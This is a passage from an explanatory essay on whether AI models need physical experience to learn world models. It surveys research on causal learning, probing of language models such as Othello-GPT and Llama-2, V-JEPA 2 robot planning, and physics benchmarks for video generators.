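This is a problem for Brooks, whose robots from the previous section were supposed to manage without an internal model by treating the world as its own best model. The theorem leaves his approach available only to agents that pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action even when the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. Even a capable long-range agent can have gaps in its model, because the bound allows large relative errors for rare events. For example, the model may omit the chance that a push shatters the glass if this happens only once in ten thousand times.

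The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent observes the current state completely, and that the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a kitchen where a broken glass stays broken. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the current state.

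Both theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, whether it learned from robots, videos or books, and neither specifies how to train one. Richens and Everitt warn that an agent can need a causal model but be unable to learn one if its training data fits several causal explanations equally well. In the experiments with the later theorem, the agents learned from recordings of random actions in an artificial world with 20 states and five possible actions. The randomness made the recordings informative, but the agents didn't need to choose the actions themselves. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the same theorem to argue that agents working in digital environments need language models that predict what those environments will do next.

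### Learning from other people's experiments

Pearl has been pessimistic about learning from observation. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered impossible for systems that learn only associations. A language model looks like a clear example of one.

But text contains more than observations. If the town in the example ran its coin-toss experiment and published the results, readers could learn, without intervening themselves, that compulsory slowing cut crashes from 21% of trips to 15.5%. Text can also name the confounder, which the two-column table left out, in a sentence like "people slow down because the road is icy". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that data from an experiment is still experimental data for someone who only reads the paper.

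They also tested whether a passive learner could pick up the method of experimenting and apply it to something new. Their simplest setup used five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained only by imitating recordings of the expert. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. In the test, D was the main way to change E, and the learner had to discover this by running its own experiments. It did, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's causal strategy much better than they matched rules based on correlation. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered at any time, the learner correctly experimented on combinations it had never seen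 the expert test.

The learner could not do this when Lampinen and colleagues let it only observe the new system. It had to act to find out about that system, even though it had not needed to act when learning how to find out.

In harder versions of the task, the learner needed verbal explanations. Objects on a screen differed in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these features determined the reward. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was unusual in all three features, so the rewards didn't show which one mattered. Learners that also trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and the same held for colour and texture. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In the four worked examples included in its input, the relevant feature was always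 one of the same two. Chinchilla could extend the method to the third feature when the examples came with explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and it did so most reliably when they came with both.

These are tidy systems with a handful of variables, and the recordings showed an expert experimenting well. Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can be much more efficient, and that they expect models with some active training to develop better causal strategies. But their results refute the idea that a system has to act *during training* to experiment later. An argument for putting physical experience first would need that idea to be true. A text-first system that gets hands at the end could use them to experiment in the same way.

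Reading also passes on writers' mistakes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine a machine that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago and explained physical events by spirits. One trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from spirits to mechanics by testing their ideas against the world, and even a model that has read about every experiment can't correct an error that nobody has tested.

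### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A passive learner can also go wrong when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. In the recordings, whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own guess as though the expert had made it and predicts a prize with complete certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

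Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, and further experience doesn't always correct it. In their second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model's training data plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely on an ordinary machine as on the best one, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any given rival, should fall to a third of what they were. But an expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best, so a model that counts its own choice as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

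In one sample run, the model played machine 3 almost every time and won on only five of 20 plays, although machine 1 was the best. In a second run, it settled on another wrong machine. The remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, which are not evidence about which machine is best, and to learn only from the payouts. In all three runs with this correction, the model ended up playing mainly machine 1.

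A language model faces the same difficulty whenever it reads back its own earlier words, because it was trained on the words of people who often knew something it does not. So does a robot controller that imitates people who could see or feel things its sensors miss. The difficulty is therefore a reason to let the model act and then correct it, but not a reason to prefer recordings of robots to text. Ortega and colleagues propose that the model choose first and an expert then show it the right choice, which requires an expert to be present during training. They considered it an open problem to learn the same thing from a fixed set of recordings, and one that a larger dataset would not solve. The original difficulty shrinks when the model can observe everything that guided the expert, or enough to work it out.

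This helps to explain why the learners in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues did so well. In the five-variable task, the expert started each episode with no knowledge hidden from the learner, and the learner saw the tests it used to find the links. Recordings of people finding something out can therefore teach better than recordings of people who already know it. For example, a robot developer could keep recordings in which an operator squeezes an unfamiliar glass, lets it slip a little and tightens the grip, as well as recordings of smooth attempts.

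### Acting without a body

None of these arguments involves a body. The variables in a causal model can be settings in a computer program as well as roads and speeds. Suppose a website slows down on days when a backup is running, and those are also the days with the most visitors. A software agent can turn off the backup, run everything again with the same simulated visitors, and compare the results. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and a cleaner one than a roboticist can usually manage, because the agent can restore the computer to its previous state and change a single setting, which nobody can do with a road.

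Silver and Sutton make the most prominent case for learning by acting in this wider sense. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. They argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people know, and that good human data is running out. They expect an "era of experience" in which most training data comes from agents acting and observing the results. These agents would learn continuously over months or years instead of in short conversations. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as exam scores or the strength of a new material, instead of a person's opinion of whether an action looks good. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach, so he now has a commercial stake in it.

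Silver and Sutton's main example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, has no body. It began with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also discuss agents that run code and use ordinary computer interfaces. When their examples involve physical equipment, such as a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory, the agent mostly operates it through software.

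Silver and Sutton's history of the field is also evidence about whether experience should come before language. Before language models, reinforcement learning systems matched or exceeded human performance at Go, chess, poker and many video games by acting in simulated worlds. These systems remained narrow, and Silver and Sutton say they never progressed to open-ended problems. Training on human text brought generality but lost the ability to discover new knowledge, and Silver and Sutton want systems that have both. Researchers have therefore already tried interaction before language on a large scale, and it did not produce general AI. This may be partly because board games are poor preparation for anything else, so the result doesn't rule out an experience-first system succeeding in a richer world.

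How much an agent learns from a digital world depends on whether that world contains the real task or a model of it. Software tests and proof checkers let an agent try out actual programs and proofs. A physics simulator only approximates the physical world, so if its designers set the friction of wet glass too low, an agent can experiment flawlessly and still learn the wrong grip. Games fall between these cases. Researchers use them to train agents, such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, and to test whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules by trial and error, as in ARC-AGI-3.

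An agent can therefore learn from software to change one thing at a time, to suspect hidden causes and to abandon an idea that fails, but not how heavy a particular glass is. That may not matter for work at a computer, but manual work requires some physical contact. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that can't learn an adequate model beforehand will have to keep learning as it acts, at whatever speed the environment allows. Much of the physical contact could still come late, however. A robot that had learned from text and code how to run an experiment could lift the glass a centimetre, detect that it was slipping, and grip harder.

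## What do models trained on text know about the physical world?

If a language model has already learned how wet glass behaves, a robot built on it has less to learn from handling objects. The model has never touched a glass, but the people who wrote its training text have, and their writing follows patterns that come from the world. The words "wet" and "dropped" appear near each other because wet things slip. The names of two towns in the same valley appear alongside mentions of the same river, football rivals and floods.

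*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) works out mathematically what models learn from some patterns of this kind. If how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, counting December and January as neighbors, then simple models that represent each word as a list of numbers arrange the months in a circle. Historical dates form a curved line, and places form a curved sheet. Larger language models develop the same shapes.

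By the same reasoning, models will learn little from text about things people rarely write down, such as how hard they were squeezing a glass when it slipped.

### Reading a board out of a network

Researchers look for this kind of knowledge by probing. A network turns its input into activations, long lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. A probe is a small second model trained to predict some property from those activations, such as the location of a city the text mentions. If it succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that property.

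The best-known case is Othello-GPT, the small model trained only on sequences of moves. In Othello, a player who places a disc flips any opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's own colour. A square can change colour several times, and the list of moves doesn't directly record these flips. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million random legal games. The move it ranked most likely to come next was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

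Li and colleagues then used a probe to classify each square as black, white or empty. It misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a similar probe on an untrained network. A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used the board state, they altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is an intervention like those in the previous section, but performed inside the network.

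*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the successful probe was itself a small neural network, so it might have worked out the board from a stored list of moves. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was wrong on more than 20% of squares. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) resolved this doubt by showing that a linear probe could read the board if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

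In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared both kinds of linear probe with a baseline that recorded who had placed each disc but ignored flips. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, the probe got 74% right and the baseline 80%, so the probe gave no evidence that the network tracks flips. When they were labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty", the probe got 99% right and the baseline 81%. The network apparently does track flips, representing each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

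In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven kinds of language model, some of which had first trained on ordinary language. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

Training on language first often slowed learning. After 200,000 games, Llama-2 made illegal moves 33.4% of the time if it had trained on language first and 16.9% if it had not. After two million games, the version trained on language made fewer illegal moves, 7.6% against 10.2%. These results are weak evidence for putting physical experience before language, also because ordinary language contains little that would help a model learn a game whose squares are represented by 60 arbitrary symbols.

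Othello is an unusually easy test of whether a model can learn about a world from symbols, because the board has only 64 squares and the list of moves completely determines its state. A written description of a kitchen, by contrast, leaves out almost everything in the kitchen.

### Maps, and what the names give away

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in models trained on real text. They gave Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures, then used linear probes to predict coordinates and dates. For places around the world, the predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that Llama-2 had learned a coherent model of the world and not just superficial statistics.

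But place names give a lot away. Someone who has never heard of a town called San-something can make a decent guess about which parts of the world to look in. Garg predicted coordinates from fragments of two to four letters and got an $R^2$ of 0.61 without any language model. The fairer question is how much of the remaining distance the probe covers:

$$\frac{0.91-0.61}{1-0.61}\approx 0.77$$

Llama-2 therefore contains much more information about locations across the world than the spelling of their names does, but this may not hold within New York City. There, the letter fragments scored 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Los Angeles, where models without special training grouped locations almost at random.

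Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a different baseline: older word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name predicted the coordinates of nearly 40,000 places with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Llama-2 did considerably better, but most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered them poorly. A probe that placed Lyon in France, but not north of Marseille, would still score well.

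Barenholtz's results weaken the claim that language models build maps, but not the claim that text contains geography, since the older word vectors were also learned from text. For a robot builder, the distinction matters mainly when a task requires precision. Knowing the right country is enough for a conversation about the weather, but it doesn't help a robot find the kitchen.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect words to a space it had not seen described in exactly that way. They drew small grids out of text characters, marked one cell and told the model that the cell's position was, say, "left". After a few examples, the largest version of GPT-3 could often use related words such as "right" correctly, even if the examples had not included them. They did the same with colours, writing each as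 three numbers for red, green and blue. The smaller models mostly failed.

GPT-3 had probably read many web pages that pair colour names with those numbers. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the whole system, which changed what each word pointed to but kept the relations between the words. The largest model did better with this than with words assigned at random. So it had apparently learned from text how the directions and colours relate to one another, and a few examples were enough to show it what each word pointed to. This is roughly what the text-first route needs, although a grid of characters is much simpler than a room. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on models' activations to recover the positions of objects in invented scenes, and their interventions on the activations suggest that the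 models use this information.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model can predict well and still have an incoherent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, without giving them a map. Given a start and a destination, the networks almost always produced a legal route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map those routes implied, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that passed over other streets.

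Their tests check whether two routes that bring a taxi to the same corner, on the way to the same destination, leave it with exactly the same possible onward routes. The networks often failed, as though the corner changed depending on how the taxi had arrived. Ordinary trips seldom exposed the problem, but detours did. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

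This fits the theorem about general agents from the previous section. An agent that reached its destination whatever happened on the way would need a sound map, but a network can handle the usual trips without one. Networks trained on random drives recovered better maps than those trained on the shortest routes, probably because random drives include corners and turns that the shortest routes leave out. Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the tests, while the one trained on games between strong players did badly.

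In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues asked whether a network that predicts motion learns the law behind it. They trained one on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict where planets would go next. Newton's law says that the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to

$$\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. After a little further training to predict forces, the network's answers did not follow this formula. The formula that fitted them best made no physical sense, and it changed from one set of solar systems to another.

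One of the networks that failed was trained only on routes and the other only on positions in space, which are both closer to physical data than to prose. People sometimes cite these results against language models, but the results are a warning about learning by predicting sequences of any kind. They apply equally to a robot model that learns by predicting the next movement from recordings of skilled operators.

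Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the force problem to three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). None of them recovered Newton's law from the numbers either. Their training text certainly included the law, but being able to recite it evidently didn't guarantee that they would apply it to unlabelled data.

Developers had trained all three of those models on images as well as text, as they now do with most frontier models, so such scores are weak evidence of what models can learn from text alone. They do show that adding images did not quickly solve the problem. In *Thinking in Space* (2024), Jihan Yang and colleagues showed models videos of walks through rooms and asked about distances, sizes and routes. People scored 79%, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45% despite training on text, images and video. Google has released several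 generations of Gemini since, so this result is better evidence of how early image-trained models performed than of what current ones can do.

Another comparison from the same year, *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* by Jiayu Wang and colleagues, gave models mazes and maps as pictures, as written descriptions or as both. Models that received only pictures often did worse than related language models that received the descriptions. But someone had already turned the pictures into words, which a robot in a real room has to do itself, so the result doesn't show that text is better for learning about space.

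### Rating a flower by smell and touch

Other researchers have tested whether models know how people experience things. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four language models rate about 4,400 words and compared the results with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people. Seven questions were about general features, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. Six were about the senses, such as how strongly people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movements of parts of the body.

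People disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between one person and another as the standard. They counted the features on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less well than people agree with each other:

| Model | Pretraining data | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
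| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The argument for physical experience predicts this decline from general features to senses to movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that knowledge about movement may depend more on having a body.

Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for features closely connected with vision, and they suggest that images helped. That is plausible, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Gemini, which had images and video, still met the standard for none of the senses. They mention that a later model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text alone, so images can't be the only way to reach that level.

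A model that fails to meet the standard can still partly match human ratings. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human rating for touch and 0.66 for use of the hand or arm, where 1 would mean that it ranked the words in exactly the same order. The models kept responding that they had no body, so the researchers had to ask how strongly *human beings* experience each thing. The test therefore measures knowledge of what people say about their experience, and a model could do well on it without being able to pick up a flower.

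Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap without giving a model any new sensory experience. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, continuing its training on a small dataset of human ratings of 2,358 words on the eleven questions about senses and movement. They then tested it on 1,572 other words, comparing which words the model and people treated as similar. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings of the senses instead raised the correlation for English words to 0.577, and also improved the model's ratings of movement, which the Dutch data did not cover.

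The ratings of 2,358 words aren't enough on their own to predict how people experience 1,572 different ones, so the model must have used information it already had about how the words relate. Much of the information was probably there before fine-tuning, and the original questions didn't elicit it. GPT-4o mini can also process images, yet before fine-tuning its ratings of how strongly people experience things by seeing had a correlation of -0.08 with human ratings. It's hard to believe that a model trained on pictures had no information about which things people can see, so low scores of this kind are weak evidence of missing knowledge.

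When Wu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions about the senses, its ratings barely improved. If training on one kind of question hardly helped with another, there is little reason to expect better ratings to lead to better control of a gripper.

### Sorting instructions alike

The studies so far compare models with people, but *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) compares text-trained models with one that had learned to act. Milano and Nolfi reasoned that the two kinds of model should organise meanings very differently if language can only produce its own, ungrounded kind of knowledge.

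Milano and Nolfi's "robot" was a simulated agent, a marker on an on-screen grid. It could turn, move forward and handle coloured balls, boxes and keys, and it learned by copying a program that could already carry out each instruction. It learned 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key". Its representation of each one began with no meaning and changed only as it learned which actions to take. For each instruction, Milano and Nolfi then listed the 15 others that the agent represented most similarly. On average, 68% to 70% of that list also appeared in the corresponding list from the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with 13% for random representations. BLIP, a model trained on images and captions, overlapped with the agent about as much as the language models did, but for CLIP, which was also trained on images and captions, the overlap was only 31%.

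This sounds like striking agreement, but the instructions explain much of it. Each combined one of six opening phrases with one of 18 objects, so every instruction shared its opening phrase with 17 others. Suppose two models agreed only that those 17 belong together and put them in completely unrelated orders. Their lists of 15 would still overlap by 15/17, or 88%. The same calculation works for shorter lists:

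| Length of list | Agent and language models | Random representations | Shared opening phrase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–5% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 5 | 24–25% | 4% | 29% |
| 10 | 46–47% | 8% | 59% |
| 15 | 68–70% | 13% | 88% |

The measured overlap never exceeds what this crude sorting would produce. The results show that learning to act and learning to predict text can both separate "pick up" from "escape from". The agent and the language models may agree on more than that, but there is no evidence of it in these results. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the instructions were simple and that this kind of similarity doesn't establish that two representations do the same job.

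*MetaOthello* (2026) examined networks trained on several versions of Othello at once. The probes for the ordinary game and for a version with different rules were only moderately similar. Yet researchers could use the ordinary game's probe to change the network's representation of the board in the other game, and it worked about as well as that game's own probe. Two representations can therefore look rather different and still work interchangeably. Presumably, two systems can also organize concepts in similar ways but differ in what they can do with them.

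## Are models trained on video and action more reliable?

Robot builders care more about whether a model's predictions come true than about how it organises its concepts. Supporters of physical training expect a model trained on video and action to predict more reliably than one trained on text. For this purpose, a reliable world model predicts correctly in conditions missing from its training data, such as a heavier glass or a darker kitchen. Its predictions also stay consistent over time, so a glass that rolls behind a kettle is still the same glass when it comes out. Finally, its predictions change correctly with the robot's action. If the robot pushes the glass from the opposite side, the model should predict that the glass will move the opposite way.

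A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a generated glass may keep its shape but fall at the wrong speed. Most of what people call "physical data" is video filmed for other reasons, with no record of any commands, so a model trained on it learns from observation rather than action.

### Predicting the picture or a summary of it

Video generators learn to produce the picture itself, and the one in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) works in a typical way. A separate network first compresses each training video into a smaller set of numbers from which it can rebuild the frames. The training procedure then mixes these numbers with random noise:

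$$z_\tau=(1-\tau)z_0+\tau\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the compressed video, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise, from 0 to 1. The generator receives the mixture along with a clean first frame and a caption, and learns to predict $\epsilon-z_0$, the direction from the video to the noise. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction, keeping the first frame fixed. The separate network turns the result back into frames.

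LeCun prefers models that never have to draw anything. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a model predicts a compressed description of the missing part of a scene. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this to video at Meta. Their training procedure hides patches of a video $y$, which leaves a partial view $x$. An encoder $E$ turns the visible part into a representation, a long list of numbers. A predictor $P$ uses that, plus markers $m$ for the positions of the hidden patches, to predict the representation of what is missing. The right answer comes from $\bar E$, a second copy of the encoder that receives the whole video. Training reduces the total difference between the two over the hidden patches:

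$$\left\lVert P(E(x),m)-\bar E(y)\right\rVert_1$$

A useless encoder could also bring this to zero by giving every video the same representation. To prevent that, the training procedure never adjusts $\bar E$ to fit the predictions. Instead, it sets the copy's parameters to a running average of the encoder's past parameters.

JEPA is appealing because it can ignore the many details in a video that are unpredictable and unimportant. A model that has to draw a football pitch must predict the position of every blade of grass, while a JEPA model can leave out the grass and keep the path of the ball. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that JEPA models also perform better than models that reconstruct pixels when part of the picture is hidden or corrupted.

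However, the representation may not keep what a task needs. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports a "velocity blind spot" in JEPA world models, including officially released ones, and a remedy that represents position and motion separately. A model that encodes one frame at a time could miss speed, since a photograph of a glass on a table doesn't show whether the glass is moving.

In *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026), Nvidia researcher Joel Jang argues for models that predict pixels. Jang's reason is that a generated video lets people check what the model has understood, because a model that accurately predicts a cup tilting must have learned the underlying dynamics. A video is certainly easier to inspect than a list of numbers, but this check requires people to judge whether the prediction is accurate, and viewers are not very good at noticing that something fell at the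 wrong rate.

### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 is the clearest case of a model that learned from video before it learned about actions. In the first stage, Assran and colleagues trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, without captions or records of control commands.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, including some failed attempts. For each frame, the predictor received the encoder's representation, the gripper's position and the gripper's next movement. It learned to predict the representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, is a world model in the roboticist's sense because giving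 it a different movement produces a different prediction.

To plan, the system needs a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in its new place. Call the photograph's representation $z_g$, the current one $z$, and the gripper's position $s$. The planner looks for the movement $a$ that minimises

$$\left\lVert P(a;s,z)-z_g\right\rVert_1$$

The system samples 800 random movements, predicts the outcome of each, keeps the ones whose predicted outcomes are closest to the photograph, and samples new movements around those. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the best movement, takes another picture and starts again. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds.

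Assran and colleagues tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and compared it with two other systems. Octo is a robot controller that imitates recorded movements. Cosmos is a video generator from Nvidia, which they trained further on robot recordings and used for planning in the same way. In the laboratory that tested all three, each system had ten attempts at each task:

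| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Octo had much more robot experience. It began with over a million robot recordings and then trained on the whole dataset from which V-JEPA 2-AC used about 23,000. V-JEPA 2-AC, which learned mostly by watching video, still did better. This is some evidence against the view that interaction data is essential, but the two systems differ in so many ways that the data may not explain the result. The comparison with Cosmos is also uneven. Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each movement, even though it considered only 80 candidates per round, so it may have done worse partly because it searched less. Ten attempts is also a small sample, which may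 explain why V-JEPA 2-AC seemed to do better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one.

Assran and colleagues made one measurement that bears directly on whether the model responds correctly to a changed action. They took a case in which the robot's arm needed to move about 10 centimetres sideways, and calculated how close to the goal the model predicted different movements would bring it. The movement it predicted would end closest was in the right direction but only about 5 centimetres long. The robot can make up the rest because it looks again after every movement. It could not do this with an action that can't be adjusted once made, such as throwing something.

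The robot also had a good deal of help. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked, because the model has to work out from the picture which way "left" is for the arm. For picking and placing, they supplied extra photographs of the cup in the gripper and near its destination. Planning further ahead is harder because each prediction builds on the last. If a model's predictions had a 98% chance of staying on track at every step, only about 36% would still be on track after 50 steps. (Real errors don't behave so neatly.)

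A 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, is trained to keep more detail in its representation about where things are. *JEPA-WAM* builds a robot controller on V-JEPA 2.1's encoder but leaves out its predictor. Good results from such a controller are evidence that the encoder represents scenes well, but they provide little evidence about how well V-JEPA 2.1 predicts.

### Spotting the impossible

Psychologists study what babies know about physics by showing them impossible events and checking whether they look longer. IntPhys adapts this test for machines, using pairs of simple animated scenes in which one scene breaks a rule of physics, for example by having an object vanish behind a screen. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the first V-JEPA was nearly 98% accurate without any training on the task. The researchers compared its predictions with what happened next and took the scene with the larger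 error to be the impossible one. A pixel-predicting model and several language models that accept video scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This comparison may overstate the advantage of learning from video by predicting representations, because the language models had to answer a question in words, while the researchers read V-JEPA's prediction errors directly. The previous section described a language model that seemed to know little about the senses until researchers changed how it answered, and the language models here may also have known more than their answers showed. V-JEPA also scored only 62% on InfLevel, another test of the same kind.

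Meta then released a harder version, IntPhys 2, together with V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. The Decoder reported that people spotted the impossible events at once, but even the best models, including V-JEPA 2, did barely better than chance. Newer models may do better, but the drop from 98% to near chance when the scenes changed suggests that the first score reflected something narrower than a general understanding of objects.

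### Falling at the wrong rate

Video generators have a similar problem. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained generators on simulated videos of coloured shapes that glided, collided or flew in an arc. The simulator followed exact laws, so they could measure how far each generated shape's motion departed from those laws. The generators were almost perfect within the range of speeds and sizes in the training data but failed outside it, and neither more data nor a larger model fixed this.

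The generators seemed to copy the most similar training video. When Kang and colleagues left middle speeds out of the training data, a ball that started at a middle speed tended to speed up or slow down towards a speed the generator had seen. Colour mattered most to similarity, then size, speed and shape, so a ball could turn into a square if squares had been that colour in training. Encouragingly, generators got much better at new combinations of familiar parts when the training data included a wider variety of combinations. A generator trained on millions of hours of video will have a near match for most everyday scenes, so it may be right most of the time without having learned a physical law.

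These generators trained only on motion, so a lack of physical data can't explain their failure. Nor can it explain why the networks in the previous section predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

Two newer tests use realistic scenes. Physics-IQ compares generated video with film of 66 real experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A generator that works from still images receives a description and the frame at the three-second mark, and has to produce the next five seconds. The scoring compares where, when and how much things move, and how closely the pixels match. A perfect score means the generated video resembles the real one as closely as the second performance does.

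In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the test and found that many of its scores were unsound. More than a third of the descriptions were unclear or wrong, and some of the footage contained irrelevant movement that counted towards the result. When they corrected these faults, the ranking of six video generators changed considerably, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third. They also note the original test's main finding, that how realistic a video looks has little to do with how well it follows physics.

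In a September 2026 comparison on the corrected test, *StrucPhysVideo* reports 45.5% for its own generator, 42.7% for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super, and 36.2% for the best closed commercial system, MiniMax H3 Max. Scores depend somewhat on who runs the test. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 40.4% for its generator, LingBot-Video, while *StrucPhysVideo* reports 37.9% for the same generator.

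*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests models without reference film, using 40 tasks in which a law predicts something measurable in the video itself. Two pendulums of equal length should take the same time to swing, even if one carries a heavier weight. A falling ball should cover a distance proportional to the square of the time. Software tracks the objects and calculates how far the video departs from the law. A separate check that the objects stay recognisable and continuous is worth 15 of the 100 points, and a video that fails it gets no credit for its physics.

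The best of eight generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76. All eight did very well at showing water settle to the same level in connected vessels, where the scene ends up still and the timing hardly matters. In free fall, every video passed the check for continuity, but the average score was only 26.61. Passing that check was worth between 12 and 15 points, so the videos earned on average only about 12 to 15 of the other 85 points, which were for physics. When a block of ice with a stone inside melted in water, which should lower the water level, no generator scored any points for physics.

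Gao and colleagues also ran their software on simple animations that obeyed the laws. These scored 97.5 on average, so the measurements work at least on simple animations. Their scores matched human judgement about which of two videos was better, or whether they were equal, 52% of the time, but people agreed with each other only 57% of the time. This low agreement between people also weakens Jang's argument that people can check a model's physics by watching its videos.

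Models built for robots don't lead both tests, as we would expect if specialised physical training were a strong advantage. Cosmos 3 Super, one such model, scored 12 points below MiniMax H3 on the test by Gao and colleagues, but 6.5 points above H3's Max version on Physics-IQ Verified. LingBot-Video, also designed with robots in mind, beat Wan 2.2 on Physics-IQ Verified but lost to it on the test by Gao and colleagues. Either the tests measure different abilities or small details of the scoring determine the order.

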